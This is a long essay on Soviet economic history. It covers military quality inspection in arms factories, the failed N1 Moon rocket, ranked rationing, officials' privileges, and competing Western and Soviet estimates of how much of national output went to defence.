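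This has saved industry 30,000 roubles and cost the army 45,000. The difference of 15,000 is waste, which the two sides could avoid with a quiet deal. For the same production cost, industry could have made 70 good guns and no bad ones, which the army would much prefer. But the delivery would then be 30 guns short, an obvious breach of contract, so the deal works only if the army helps to hide the shortfall.

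In a market economy, the army might have bought the gun factory or signed a long-term contract with it. In 1927, Soviet army commanders asked for a large say in running the arms industry, but Stalin's government refused. Harrison and Markevich think Stalin wanted to keep soldiers and industrialists at odds. Long-term contracts weren't possible either, because the authorities rewrote all contracts every year.

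Every factory had its own quality-control department, but the director controlled its staff. Before the war, the head of quality control at one armament factory refused to pass defective goods unless the director ordered it in writing. The director backed down but sacked him two months later.

### The army's inspectors

In 1930 the army began stationing its own inspectors in the factories. These military representatives, or voenpredy, could go anywhere on the site at any hour and read any document on production. They could reject faulty goods and, if necessary, stop production. By 1940 there were 20,281 of them, including their civilian staff. They were well paid, and the army considered it normal for acceptance work to take up no more than half of their time. During the war the army refused three times to merge its separate inspectorates, which would have freed officers for the front.

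Military representatives rejected a great deal of what the factories made. According to Harrison and Simonov, more than half of the shells and rifle cartridges that industry made in 1931 failed inspection. In the first two months of 1934, the gun factory at Tula, south of Moscow, submitted 3,000 carbines for acceptance a total of 23,000 times, or almost eight times each on average. In 1940, one munitions factory's own quality department scrapped 2.7 per cent of 6.6 million shell cases, and the military representative then scrapped another 10.5 per cent. Two armament factories had more than 40 per cent of their output rejected in 1946–47.

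Markevich and Harrison offer a model of why rejections continued even after the two sides had time to learn each other's standards. To use invented numbers, suppose that the army always expects goods to be 10 points better on a quality scale than last year's, and rejects 2 per cent of output for every point by which they fall short. Factories try to improve when their goods are rejected, but each improvement takes more effort than the last, and eventually quality stops rising. The goods are then 10 points below what the army expects, so it rejects 20 per cent of them every year. If it rejected fewer, the factories would let quality slip. The factories put up with the rejections because they lead the army to believe that its standards are hard to meet.

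During the war the inspectors had to be more lenient because the front needed tanks. The records of tank factory no. 183, which combined plants evacuated from five cities, show how many faults the inspectors let through.

| Tanks at factory no. 183 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accepted with no defects, per cent | 7 | 14 | 29.4 | 49 |
| Average defects per accepted tank | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
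| Needed re-testing, per cent | 36 | 13.8 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

Inspectors eventually accepted 99 per cent of the tanks that the tank industry supplied in July 1943. The historian Arsenii Ermolov found that technical faults accounted for 12 per cent of tank losses during the war. A senior officer remembered a battle near Stalingrad in which only about a quarter of the Soviet tanks took part.

This evidence makes Soviet weapons look worse than they were because it comes from ministries and auditors whose job was to record complaints, as Markevich and Harrison themselves point out. A tank that fell short of its contract could still beat a German tank, and the T-34 earned a good reputation for ruggedness and firepower. Quality at factory no. 183 also improved quickly once its workers had some experience.

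### How factories fought back

A manager who had goods rejected could appeal to higher officials, and some appeals were dangerous for the inspector. In April 1938, during the Great Terror, a workshop chief at an aircraft factory wrote to Nikolai Ezhov, the head of the secret police, accusing the military representative of sabotage for scrapping good parts. The ministry investigated and sided with the factory, and it mentioned the representative's links with arrested "enemies of the people". The outcome is unknown. But after a similar complaint in 1946, a commission found that the inspectors had been right to scrap every item.

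Managers also tried to win over the inspectors. By 1933 defence plants commonly set aside money to reward them, often according to how much output they passed. The defence ministry banned such payments, and managers offered flats, furniture and cars instead, until the ministry banned those too. Markevich and Harrison found only one documented case of attempted bribery, in 1936, when a director offered cash to get substandard munitions for Spain accepted. The lack of other cases may mean that the inspectors were honest, or that the army covered for them. Some of the relevant files are still secret or missing.

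The most common arrangement was the quiet deal from the gun example. Factories reported goods as finished when they still needed another five to twenty days, and the inspectors accepted this. In April 1944 an inspector and a factory director signed a telegram reporting that the plant had met 101.5 per cent of its plan, although both knew that the figure included some of May's output. Military representatives had reported only two of all the cases of false reporting that Communist Party auditors uncovered. Harrison and Markevich interpret this as a trade in which the army accepted late delivery in return for better workmanship. Their interpretation fits the evidence well, but inspectors who were tired of arguing would have behaved in much the same way.

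### Boots, refrigerators and the ordinary shopper

The army had less success with goods from civilian industry. In 1937 auditors found that up to half of the army boots military representatives had accepted at some factories were substandard. Each inspector had to cover four to six factories or more, and the ministry for light industry had been considering draft rules on boot inspection for two years. In 1940 auditors found that inspectors at clothing and textile factories were still passing bad goods "on a massive scale".

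These figures come from the factories where auditors found trouble, so they aren't an industry average. But the buyer was the most powerful customer in the country and had at least some inspectors of its own. A family buying boots from the same industry had no inspectors, and could either go without or buy the boots and mend them.

High rejection rates can be a sign of better goods. A shell factory with a third of its output rejected may well have delivered better products than a shoe factory with none rejected, because shops accepted whatever they were sent. Mikhail Agursky, an émigré who had worked in Soviet defence research, said that some plants made much the same product in three grades, on separate assembly lines with different pay. The best grade went to the military, the next to export and the worst to Soviet customers.

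### From Sputnik to the N1

The space programme grew out of this privileged sector. After the war, the ministry of armament took charge of long-range missiles. The chief designer, Sergei Korolev, and his engineers built the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. They had planned to use it to launch a much heavier scientific satellite, but that was late, so they quickly built Sputnik, a simple metal sphere with a radio transmitter. An R-7 put it into orbit in October 1957, about six weeks after the missile's first successful long-range flight. In April 1961 a rocket of the same family carried Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space.

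Priority suited this sort of task because the goal was clear, a fairly small group of designers could pursue it, and the armed forces wanted the missile anyway. Once the missile existed, a satellite cost little extra.

Sending people to the Moon was harder. President Kennedy committed the United States to a landing in 1961, but Soviet leaders didn't do the same until August 1964. They gave the landing to Korolev and a separate flight around the Moon to a rival designer, Vladimir Chelomei. Korolev had quarrelled over fuels with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, so he turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau made aircraft engines. Kuznetsov's engines were relatively small, so the first stage of Korolev's Moon rocket, the N1, needed thirty of them.

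Those engines were an extreme case of experience goods, because a test firing used one up. Engineers therefore fired a few from each batch and trusted the rest. Unlike the Americans with the Saturn V, they never fired the complete first stage on the ground, because they had not built a test stand for it. The N1 flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972 and failed each time before the first stage had finished firing. The second attempt wrecked the launch pad. The leadership stopped the programme in 1974.

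High priority could get Korolev metal and engineers, but it couldn't make Glushko cooperate, and it helped less when a rival had it too. Bad organisation was only one cause of the failure. With more money and an earlier start, the programme could have built a test stand. The armed forces had little use for a rocket of that size, and the leaders seem to have wanted missiles much more than a man on the Moon.

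Hildebrandt and Staugaard describe a slower problem that affected the whole defence sector. As weapons became more complex, they depended more on the general technical level of the economy, which the priority system had held back for decades. A plant that made its own bolts in the 1930s could do without the civilian economy more easily than one that needed advanced electronics in the 1970s.

### Efficient, or only well supplied?

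Later Soviet commentators often held up the defence industry as a model for civilian managers. Whether it deserved this depends on the meaning of efficiency. A factory is technically efficient if it produces as much as possible from the steel and labour it uses. The economy is efficient in a wider sense only if that steel and labour wouldn't have been worth more elsewhere. Ericson thinks the defence sector failed by the wider standard and looked good partly because other sectors bore its costs. His model can't be used to test whether defence plants were technically efficient, because it assumes they were.

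Officially, a weapons factory received its planned costs plus 3 per cent. In practice, factories withheld their cost figures until they were already delivering, sometimes on grounds of secrecy, and the army then had to cover whatever they had spent, including the cost of faulty work. In 1937 Grigorii Grinko, the finance minister, pointed out that factories could also sell their rejects on the side. Harrison and Simonov add that, with so much in short supply, a reject could easily fetch more than the official price of a sound product. When it did, the factory had a reason to make defective goods.

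Some of the evidence shows only that the army overpaid. In 1935 it was buying a chemical for 123,900 roubles a tonne that cost at most 70,000 to make, and an official in 1961 found profit margins of 30 to 40 per cent. High profits aren't waste in themselves, since even a well-run factory could overcharge the army. But, as with any soft budget, the factory had little reason to keep its costs down. The millions of scrapped shells and cartridges were certainly waste. Stansfield Turner, a director of the CIA, called the Soviet method "brute force", meaning that the military got good weapons by making a great many and rejecting many of them.

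Still, the defence sector had advantages besides its supplies. Aircraft designers competed to have their designs adopted, which was rare in Soviet industry. From 1933 the defence ministry pushed arms factories to work from standard drawings, so that parts from different plants would fit together. The customer also had representatives in the factories who could reject what they produced.

In the 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev's government tried to extend military-style inspection to civilian industry, under a former leader of the aircraft industry. Harrison and Simonov judge the attempt ineffective, which suggests that inspectors alone had not made Soviet weapons good. They explain that military inspection had relied on the best materials and the most skilled workers, which couldn't go to every factory at once. That is probably the main reason the attempt failed, but it may also have mattered that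 the new inspectors worked for the state rather than for the people who would use the products, whereas military representatives had worked for the army that would use the weapons.

The defence sector was good at getting what the rulers wanted, but there is little sign that it did so efficiently, and some of what households gave up for defence added nothing to it. Cutting that waste wouldn't necessarily have helped households. Suppose that better management in the invented economy reduces the labour needed for every unit by 10 per cent. Total output rises from 80 to 88.9. Households get all of the extra 8.9 if the rulers leave military output at 30, and none of it if they raise military output to 38.9.

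## 1931 to 1991: ranked rations, closed shops and officials' privileges

After supplying weapons plants and steelworks, the state divided what was left of the country's output among households. It ranked people much as it ranked industries, giving priority to those whose work mattered most to industrialisation.

### Rations by rank

The state began rationing bread in March 1929. Sokolov (2021) explains that heavy investment and falling farm output had caused inflation, while officials held shop prices so low that demand exceeded supply. Rationing spread to other foods and was nationwide by 1931.

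Officials put towns and enterprises on lists according to their importance to industry. From the spring of 1932 the central government guaranteed a bread ration only to the top two lists. The size of a ration also depended on a person's occupation. A high place on the lists didn't ensure regular meals. In 1931 the government gave Stalingrad central supplies because it was an important industrial centre, but the city had trouble getting food until rationing ended in 1935.

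Elena Osokina's *Une hiérarchie de la pauvreté* (1998) describes the result as a "hierarchy of poverty". According to Osokina, the state left villages to starve, and most townspeople, including the workers building the new industries, were constantly undernourished. Even the ruling class barely reached the material comfort of the upper middle class in capitalist countries, though it had far more power than Western elites. Marinenko's *All the Best for Children* shows that officials in Siberia supplied children on the "residual principle", from whatever was left over. Many of these children were half-starved, despite the Soviet slogan that gives the work its title.

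Rationing returned during the Second World War. At first the main categories were manual workers, office workers, dependants and children under 12. From February 1942 the state added a card with higher rations for workers in defence industries. An American telegram from January 1942, in US State Department records, gives the daily bread rations: 800 grams for defence workers, 600 for other manual workers, 500 for office workers and 400 for adult dependants and children. Defence workers and other manual workers were entitled to the same 2.2 kilograms of meat and 5 kilograms of potatoes a month, so defence workers' only advantage was in bread.

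Historians interpret the rations of the 1930s differently. Osokina sees state supply as one of the foundations of a new social order and, in a chapter heading in *Our daily bread*, calls rationing "the carrot and the stick of the industrialization drive". *End of Rationing*, from the online archive Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, instead describes rationing as an improvised response to disastrous conditions, which the state dropped when they improved. Julie Hessler's research on Soviet trade also suggests this, as she finds a repeated pattern of crisis and recovery in surveys of household budgets. But Hessler acknowledges in *Appendix D. Household budget data and consumption trends* that the surveys left out servants, independent artisans, the unemployed and other groups, most of them poor. The surveys are therefore a weak guide to how people at the bottom of the ranking lived.

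The dates suggest that rationing was an emergency measure. The state abolished bread rationing in January 1935 and other food rationing that October, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had wanted ration cards as a permanent way to rank people. But the rulers chose to put steelworkers before schoolchildren, and an emergency doesn't explain that choice.

When the state ended rationing, it greatly increased food prices to keep the shops from emptying. It raised wages enough to cover only part of the increase, which left many townspeople worse off. But wages became a stronger incentive, because people could now choose what to buy with them.

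### Who got a car

Cars and trucks were even harder to get than food. The Soviet Union made few of them in 1933, and collectivisation had drastically reduced the number of horses they were supposed to replace. Most vehicles went to ministries and regions under quarterly plans. The leadership gave out the rest by decree, and anyone could apply by writing to the government, or to Molotov, who ran the three-man commission that decided on the requests.

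Lazarev and Gregory (2003), in *Commissars and cars*, used these letters to test what the leaders were trying to achieve. They collected 557 civilian requests from 1933, 92 per cent of those that survive, and recorded who asked, for how many vehicles, with whose support and on what grounds. They then estimated how much each of these factors affected the number of vehicles granted, holding the others constant.

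If the leaders were acting as economic planners, requests for vehicles should have been more successful when they came from priority industries, had the planners' support or explained how a truck would raise production. Under Lazarev and Gregory's alternative, "political gift exchange", the leaders gave vehicles to people whose loyalty they wanted, so connections should have mattered more than production.

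Connections did matter more. Seventy per cent of the requests got nothing, 16 per cent got some of what they asked for and 14 per cent got all of it. Applicants did better if a top leader backed them, if they were famous or if they signed in their own name instead of their organisation's. Support from planners made no measurable difference, and economic arguments if anything did slight harm. The two ways of distributing vehicles also favoured very different users:

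| Share of vehicles in 1933, per cent | Quarterly plans | By decree |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agriculture and food industry | 45.4 | 12.3 |
| Heavy industry | 17.9 | 1.1 |
| Communist Party | 0.9 | 12.5 |
| Arts and media | 0.1 | 8.8 |
| Research institutions | 0.0 | 6.4 |

Heavy industry's ministry had its own reserve of vehicles and seldom needed to ask for more, so its tiny share in the last column doesn't mean that the leaders had turned against it.

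Some individual cases are odd. A delegation of Young Communists from Poltava, in Ukraine, spent two weeks in Moscow looking for support, got a promise from Molotov's deputy and went home with nothing. The Moscow-based news agency TASS was turned down at first, but it found out when new cars had arrived, wrote again and got some. The government of Chuvashia, a region on the Volga, asked for ten trucks and received twenty cars, as a reward for its economic achievements.

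The gift explanation fits these results better than the planning one, but it has some problems. Applicants who pledged loyalty to socialism did worse, which is strange if the leaders were buying loyalty. Lazarev and Gregory had allowed for this by suggesting that only outsiders would need to make such pledges, so a pledge could have helped or hurt without counting against their theory. Support from an applicant's superior helped, but the planning explanation predicts that too. All the features together predicted the outcomes only weakly.

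The economic arguments may also have failed because the leaders never saw them. An adviser named Gorbachev (probably no relation to Mikhail Gorbachev) processed most of the letters. He typically underlined the applicant's name and the number of vehicles, and left out the often detailed calculations of what they were for. Lazarev and Gregory think the leaders didn't want rules that would limit their freedom to choose. That may be right, but a small office with too many letters to handle would have produced much the same result.

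The requests also come from a single year, when repression was relatively mild. By 1940 distribution by decree accounted for more than 30 per cent of vehicle transactions. Lazarev and Gregory (2008) found in *The wheels of a command economy* that even vehicles allotted under the quarterly plans didn't always arrive, because wholesalers kept some for themselves.

### Privileges that came with the post

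The vehicles were officially for work, and even well-known writers who asked for one said it would help them collect material for their books. Other benefits were more openly personal. After the war, the nomenklatura, the holders of posts that required Communist Party approval, had a separate supply system. Depending on their rank, they could use shops and canteens closed to the public, a state-owned country house (dacha), and an official car with a driver. The "Kremlin ration" gave senior officials good food that ordinary shops rarely had. The Health Ministry's Fourth Main Directorate ran separate clinics and hospitals for the leadership.

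The hard-currency stores sold imported and scarce goods for foreign money or special certificates, so a Soviet engineer who had worked abroad could shop there without being a senior official. Closed distribution also served people well below the elite. Important factories had their own shops and canteens for their workers, and weapons towns had better supplies.

The rulers gave officials privileges rather than simply paying them more, perhaps because higher salaries in a shortage economy could have led only to longer waits for goods. Harrison (2020), in *Soviet and Russian Inequality*, gives this as the reason Stalin sent goods to restless towns instead of raising wages there.

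Payment in kind also gave the rulers more control over officials. A dismissed official could keep the roubles he had saved, but he couldn't save up a place in a clinic or leave a state dacha to his children. A minister who lost his post could lose his house, his doctor and his food supply at the same time, with little chance of buying anything as good. Officials therefore risked a lot by disobeying, even after Stalin's death, when those who fell from favour no longer had to fear being shot.

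The benefits were therefore somewhat different from the gifts that Lazarev and Gregory describe. They argue that a gift wins loyalty because the giver could have withheld it, so a benefit that everyone gets under a fixed rule hardly counts as one. Once a dacha came automatically with a certain rank, a minister had little reason to be grateful for it, though he still had reason to be loyal to whoever could remove him from that rank.

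### What the income figures miss

Few of these benefits appear in estimates of Soviet incomes, which look remarkably equal. According to Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman (2018), *From Soviets to oligarchs*, the top 10 per cent of adults received 45 to 50 per cent of income in 1905, 20 to 25 per cent in the Soviet period and 45 to 50 per cent again by the late 1990s. The top 1 per cent received only 4 to 5 per cent in Soviet times, or four to five times the average income. These shares rose somewhat under Stalin and then fell until about 1980.

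Other research also finds that incomes became more equal after Stalin. According to the blog Nintil's summary of a 1977 article by the economist Alastair McAuley, the ratio of incomes near the top of the distribution to those near the bottom fell by around 40 per cent from 1956 to 1965, because the earnings of the poor grew much faster.

Harrison accepts that official incomes were unusually equal but doubts that this made the system good for the poor. Much of what the rich lost went to the state, so incomes could become more equal without the poor gaining anything. By his rough figures, household consumption fell from about 80 per cent of national product in 1913 to about 50 per cent in 1940, and stayed near that level after the war.

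The estimates also seem to rely mainly on wages, which Harrison says made up less than a third of household income in 1928 and nearly 70 per cent in 1956. Collective farmers received no wage in those years, only an uncertain share of what their farm had left, and tens of millions of them were among the poorest people in the country. If the estimates omit these farmers, they miss much of the inequality of the Stalin years and most of the people who died in the famine of 1932–33.

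Two people with the same income could also live very differently. One might buy meat at the official price in a closed shop, while the other queued for it or paid more at a market. Harrison thinks it possible, even likely, that consumption was more unequal than income in the Soviet Union, whereas the reverse is usually true in market economies. He admits this may never be more than a conjecture, because data on consumption are scarce. Illegal earnings make the comparison harder still, since nobody knows whether they went mostly to the rich or the poor.

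Novokmet and colleagues largely agree that their figures leave out officials' privileges. They think special shops and holiday facilities may have given some of the top 1 per cent a standard of living well above four or five times the average, though probably still below that of the richest Russians under the tsars or after 1991. They say they cannot measure the effect of these privileges.

### How much the privileges cost everyone else

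A rough calculation can show whether privileges could have been a major cause of low consumption. Suppose that recorded household consumption was 100 units and that the top 1 per cent received 4.5, in line with their measured share of income. Suppose also, fairly generously, that their privileges were worth another 4.5 units that the figures missed, doubling their consumption. If the state had divided those hidden 4.5 units among the other 99 per cent, who had 95.5, their consumption would have risen by just under 5 per cent.

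With household consumption at half of national product, privileges on that scale would have cost about 2 per cent of it. By Harrison's figures, households' share had fallen about 30 percentage points since 1913. Even if the privileges were worth twice as much as this guess, arms and investment would account for far more of what households gave up. The privileges probably reduced supplies of some goods more than others, since closed shops must have taken a larger share of good meat and imported medicine than of bread or cloth. People still noticed the privileges, and in the late 1980s Boris Yeltsin became popular partly by attacking them.

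Privileges may also have harmed consumers, more plausibly by making shortages less urgent to the people who ran the economy than by keeping them from finding out how everyone else lived. A minister whose family never queued for soap had no personal reason to fix the supply. There is less evidence than one might expect that privilege kept leaders ignorant. Stalin received regular police reports on workers' complaints, and the leaders who planned a commission on pantyhose in the early 1980s clearly knew there was a problem. Leaders most clearly missed useful information in the pile of vehicle requests in 1933, but that was because one adviser had too many letters to read carefully.

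## 1941 to 1991: what the military took from households

Soviet households gave up far more for the armed forces than for officials' dachas and closed shops. Economists describe the choice between arms and consumer goods with a production frontier, a line showing the most a country can make of one for each amount of the other. In a hypothetical economy that can produce 100 units of goods and needs 25 for investment, households can have up to 60 units if the military takes 15, and up to 45 if it takes 30.

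Households can lose goods when rulers shift production to arms, but also when bad planning reduces total output. Suppose an economy could produce 100 units, and its rulers insist on 15 for the military and 25 for investment. If waste destroys 10 units, households get 50 instead of 60, even though the military gets no more than before.

According to *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison 2003), the state budget did much to determine how the Soviet Union divided its output between military and civilian uses. Supply plans set how much fuel, furniture and building material the country should make, but families, factories and barracks could all use these goods. Money from the investment and military budgets let builders and officers claim what they needed, and households could buy the rest.

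### The war years

Germany's invasion in June 1941 reduced what the Soviet economy could produce and shifted production toward the military. Harrison (1994) estimates in *The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II* that output fell by at least two-fifths between 1940 and 1942. At the end of 1941 industry was producing half as much as before the war. Yet arms factories made two to three times as many munitions in the third quarter of that year as in the first. Output of many weapons then dropped as factories moved east, but overall war production was growing again in 1942.

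Harrison's *Providing for Defense* puts the military's share of gross national product (GNP, roughly a country's total output) at 17 per cent in 1940, 28 per cent in 1941 and 61 per cent in both 1942 and 1943. On a scale where 1940 output is 100, the military took 17 that year and left 83 for civilians. If output had fallen to 60 by 1942, the military took about 37 and left about 23. By this rough estimate, the amount left for civilians fell by 72 per cent, or about 68 per cent counting imports, including Allied aid.

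Household consumption may have fallen less than this, because the 83 units also included investment, which the government could cut. The military's larger share caused only part of the fall in civilian uses. If that share had stayed at 17 per cent, civilian uses would still have fallen from 83 units to 50 because the economy was so much smaller.

Hitler had expected the Soviet Union to fall apart under the strain because it was so poor. Harrison notes that it was the only country in the war to suffer a serious invasion without promptly collapsing. People kept working even though they consumed much less than in 1940, perhaps because they feared a German victory more than hunger. In Gregory and Harrison's model, their reservation wage, the lowest pay they would work for, must have been much lower in wartime.

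These military shares are measured in 1937 prices. At 1942 prices, and on a slightly different measure of output, the military took only 33 per cent. Food prices had soared while weapons had become much cheaper to make. The choice of prices caused even more trouble after the war.

### Secret budgets and arbitrary prices

In the 1970s and early 1980s, the published Soviet budget put military spending at 17 to 18 billion roubles a year, which was 2.8 per cent of GNP in 1980. These figures were false because officials had moved weapons purchases and military research into the budget for the civilian economy. Harrison thinks they did so to influence arms-control talks. Gorbachev recalled that only two or three people had access to the real data, and that even Politburo members couldn't see them.

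Even an honest budget would have been misleading, because the state set the prices. The price the military paid for a tank left out subsidies to the tank factory and its suppliers. The economist Dmitri Steinberg estimated that weapons bought for 34.2 billion roubles in 1988 had actually cost 78.9 billion. The state also paid conscripts very little, so their wages understated what the economy lost by taking young men from farms and factories.

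Soviet statistics counted tanks and missiles as machinery, along with tractors and lathes. William T. Lee, a former CIA employee, estimated weapons purchases by taking total machinery output and subtracting what civilians and other industries seemed to use. With this method, a small error in the civilian figure can cause a much larger one in the weapons figure. Suppose machinery output is 100 and an analyst puts civilian use at 80, which leaves 20 for weapons. If civilian use was really 84, only 16 went to weapons, so underestimating civilian use by about 5 per cent has made the weapons estimate 25 per cent too high. An archival document from 1937 shows Soviet officials worrying that published figures for heavy industry could be used to work out how many arms the country was buying.

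### Building blocks

The CIA ignored the official Soviet defense budget and made its own estimate. It counted the troops, ships, aircraft and missiles it could observe, multiplied each count by a price and added up the results. It was fairly confident in its figures for large visible items and less confident in those for research and running costs.

The CIA seldom knew what a weapon cost in roubles. For about 40 per cent of total spending, it estimated what the equipment would have cost the American military in dollars, then converted this into roubles using ratios from a small sample of Soviet goods. For example, 1,000 tanks that would cost $500,000 each in America would come to 150 million roubles if a dollar's worth of such equipment cost 0.3 roubles to make in the Soviet Union, and 300 million if it cost 0.6.

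The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* (1975) estimated that defence took 6 to 8 per cent of Soviet GNP, compared with 6 per cent in the United States. The CIA thought it had probably missed no more than 20 per cent of Soviet defence spending, but in 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate. A later CIA document, *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, put the share at 11 to 12 per cent on the American definition of defence, and 12 to 13 per cent on a broader definition that Soviet practice might require.

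The revision followed a leaked Soviet figure of 50 billion roubles for 1970, more than twice what the CIA had estimated for that year. The CIA said it was already correcting its prices and would have raised the estimate anyway. Lee and another critic, Steven Rosefielde, accused it of bad faith, although their own rouble totals ended up close to the CIA's revised ones.

Where the CIA had only corrected prices, its revision raised the estimated cost of the Soviet military but not its estimated size. The 1,000 tanks in the example were still 1,000 tanks, but they had cost the economy about twice as much as the CIA had believed. This made Soviet arms factories look less efficient and the sacrifice by civilians larger. The revision also changed the estimated trend in the military share. According to *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets*, a press article from the time, the old figures had shown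 it falling from about 12 per cent in the mid-1950s to about 6 per cent in the mid-1970s, whereas the CIA now thought it had been flat.

The CIA also valued Soviet forces in dollars, which produced more alarming numbers. Its paper *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* put the cost of the Soviet effort in 1976 at about $120 billion, a third more than the United States spent. This figure measures the size of the effort, because it values each Soviet conscript at American rates of pay. The Soviet government paid in roubles, and conscripts cost it little. The CIA's accounts for 1973 put the same forces at 10 per cent of Soviet GNP at dollar prices but only 7 per cent at rouble prices.

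### How large was the share?

Harrison compares estimates for 1980, which range from under 3 per cent of GNP to about a quarter.

| Estimate for 1980 | What it is based on | Per cent of GNP |
|---|---|---:|
| Published Soviet budget | Mainly the running costs of the forces | 2.8 |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | Official budget plus parts of other state spending | 7.9 |
| Soviet figures on the basis released in 1989 | Adds weapons and research, at official prices | 7.9 |
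| Dmitri Steinberg | Reconstructed national accounts, including hidden flows | 13.1 |
| CIA | Building blocks | 15.2 |
| William T. Lee | Machinery left over after civilian uses, plus other costs | 15.0–17.1 |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | Official budget plus other state spending | 15.5–17.3 |
| Konoplev report, adjusted | Forces, weapons, research and forces abroad | 22.3–24.6 |

The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* (1986) reports that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency agreed that the Soviet Union spent 12 to 14 per cent of its output on defence in the early 1970s, rising to 15 to 17 per cent in the early 1980s because military spending had grown faster than the economy. It gives a much lower American share of 6.7 per cent for 1986.

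The Konoplev report was apparently written for the Soviet leadership in January 1981. Someone sent a photocopy, unasked, to the British economist Peter Wiles in the early 1990s. Its figures are suspiciously neat. For 1976 to 1980, upkeep of the forces is exactly 40 per cent of the total, weapons exactly 25 per cent, and research 10 per cent. Harrison gave the document 21 points out of 40 on four tests of authenticity, "about what one would get by tossing a coin". Gorbachev's memoirs also mention a share of 20 per cent, but he never explained where the figure came from.

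The 1989 figures are probably too low, because they use official prices. Adding the 45 billion roubles of subsidies that Steinberg found for 1988 to the official defence figure of 77 billion for 1989 would raise the share from about 8 per cent of GNP to about 13. The years don't quite match, but by this estimate subsidised prices could account for most of the gap between the Soviet figure and the lower Western ones. A share of 13 to 17 per cent around 1980 therefore seems the best guess, at least twice the American share. *The Politburo's Holy of Holies*, a book chapter on the defence sector, describes four decades of peace with military spending at a wartime level. That could be true compared with 1940, but not with 1942.

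### What half the military budget could have bought

Suppose the military took 15 per cent of GNP and households consumed 57 per cent, which was their share in the CIA's rouble accounts for 1970. Halving military spending would have freed 7.5 per cent of GNP. If every rouble had gone to households, then

rise in consumption = 7.5 ÷ 57 = 13 per cent

The rise would have been 7 per cent if the military share was 8 per cent, and about 22 per cent if it was 25 per cent, as the Konoplev report suggests. Even a 22 per cent rise wouldn't have made Soviet households rich, but a gain of 13 per cent would still have been considerable for people short of meat and living space.

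In practice, households would have received less than this, for reasons the CIA set out in 1975. A submarine yard can't easily make washing machines. A tank factory could have made tractors well enough if it had kept its priority for steel and skilled workers, but priority works only for a few factories at a time. A large transfer would have put most plants into the ordinary civilian economy, where deliveries were unreliable and customers couldn't reject bad goods.

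Civilian producers also wasted much of what they already had. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev's Economy* (1988), a digest of a study for the US Congress, reports that locomotive builders lost 638 pounds of every ton of steel in machining. A quarter of construction projects had been under way for ten to twenty years. In 1985 shops returned millions of pairs of shoes and other goods to the factories for poor workmanship. If resources taken from the military had been only half as productive in civilian use, consumption would have risen by 6 to 7 per cent instead of 13.

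Some resources, however, moved easily from military to civilian use. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, demobilised about 4 million men. More than a quarter of them went to the New Lands, a region the government was opening up for grain, and others went into construction. The CIA thought this had helped ease severe shortages of grain and housing. Soldiers could drive tractors and lay bricks without anyone having to rebuild a factory, and they were leaving the army when the labour force was growing by only 1 per cent a year.

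### Gorbachev's conversion of defence plants

Soviet leaders had tried since the 1960s to improve civilian industry by giving it managers and methods from the defence sector. In 1988 Gorbachev went further and began transferring the defence sector's capacity and some of its priority to civilian production. The RAND study *Perestroika and Change in Soviet Weapons Acquisition* (Alexander, 1990) describes what happened next.

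The defence ministries took over factories from a dissolved ministry for the light and food industries and invested in food-processing equipment. They also had to make more consumer goods. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced cuts in military procurement, which soon reduced weapons orders.

Weapons production suffered immediately, while the benefit to consumers was less certain. The government ran conversion as a campaign, without a detailed central plan. Its market reforms, such as wholesale trade and freer prices, weren't going as planned either. Managers used to getting supplies first now had the problems of any civilian factory, including unreliable deliveries and weak links with customers. Alexander nevertheless expected civilian output to grow and improve somewhat, perhaps enough for ordinary consumers to notice.

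This supports the CIA's 1975 warning that resources would be less productive outside the defence sector. But it is a poor test of what a large cut in arms could have done. Alexander was writing less than three years after conversion began, and military spending peaked only in 1988–89, by a later official account. In 1990 the whole economy began to collapse. Gorbachev was trying to convert factories while the planning system that supplied them was breaking down, so households had little time to benefit from the savings.

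### Arms or low productivity?

One could blame the shortage of consumer goods mainly on the armed forces, which took an even larger share of the best resources than of GNP. The CIA estimated that in 1970 they used about 90 per cent of the country's integrated circuits and 60 per cent of its electronics, and they employed most of its best scientists and engineers. Military spending kept growing for two decades while economic growth slowed. Becker (1981), in *The Burden of Soviet Defense*, another RAND study, doubted that foreign threats explained much of the increase and attributed it mainly to the leaders' own priorities. Growth in spending slowed in the mid-1970s, but the CIA still counted more than 15,000 new tanks and 5,000 fighters bought between 1976 and 1983.

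But a direct trade-off is hard to find in the growth figures. In the late 1950s military spending fell, and growth in industrial output slowed anyway. The CIA found no strong statistical link between military spending and either consumption or investment. It then simulated an economy that had held defence to 6 per cent of GNP from 1951 to 1971 and put the savings mainly into industry and construction. Annual growth rose only from 6.1 to 6.4 per cent, and GNP in 1971 was 5.5 per cent higher. A different formula gave growth of 6.2 per cent. The CIA produced these results before it doubled its estimate of military spending, so the true loss was probably larger.

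The simulation showed a bigger problem in the civilian economy. Outside farming and services, each extra rouble of capital added 0.66 roubles to yearly output in the early 1950s but only 0.28 in the late 1960s. The CIA suspected that weak incentives and a cumbersome bureaucracy were to blame.

Figures in Air & Space Forces Magazine suggest that Soviet households lost more consumption to slower growth than they would have gained from halving the military budget. GNP grew by about 4 per cent a year from 1969 to 1975, and by 2 per cent from 1975 to 1985. If it had kept growing at 4 per cent, it would have been 21 per cent larger by 1985, and households with the same share of output would have had 21 per cent more to consume. Halving a military budget of 15 per cent of GNP would have given them at most 13 per cent more.

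Productivity explains only part of the slowdown, since supplies of labour, raw materials and capital were also growing more slowly. The two causes were linked, because civilian factories that kept losing steel and engineers to weapons plants were bound to be less productive. But military research also helped to develop passenger jets and computers, and the army taught trades to conscripts who had few skills.

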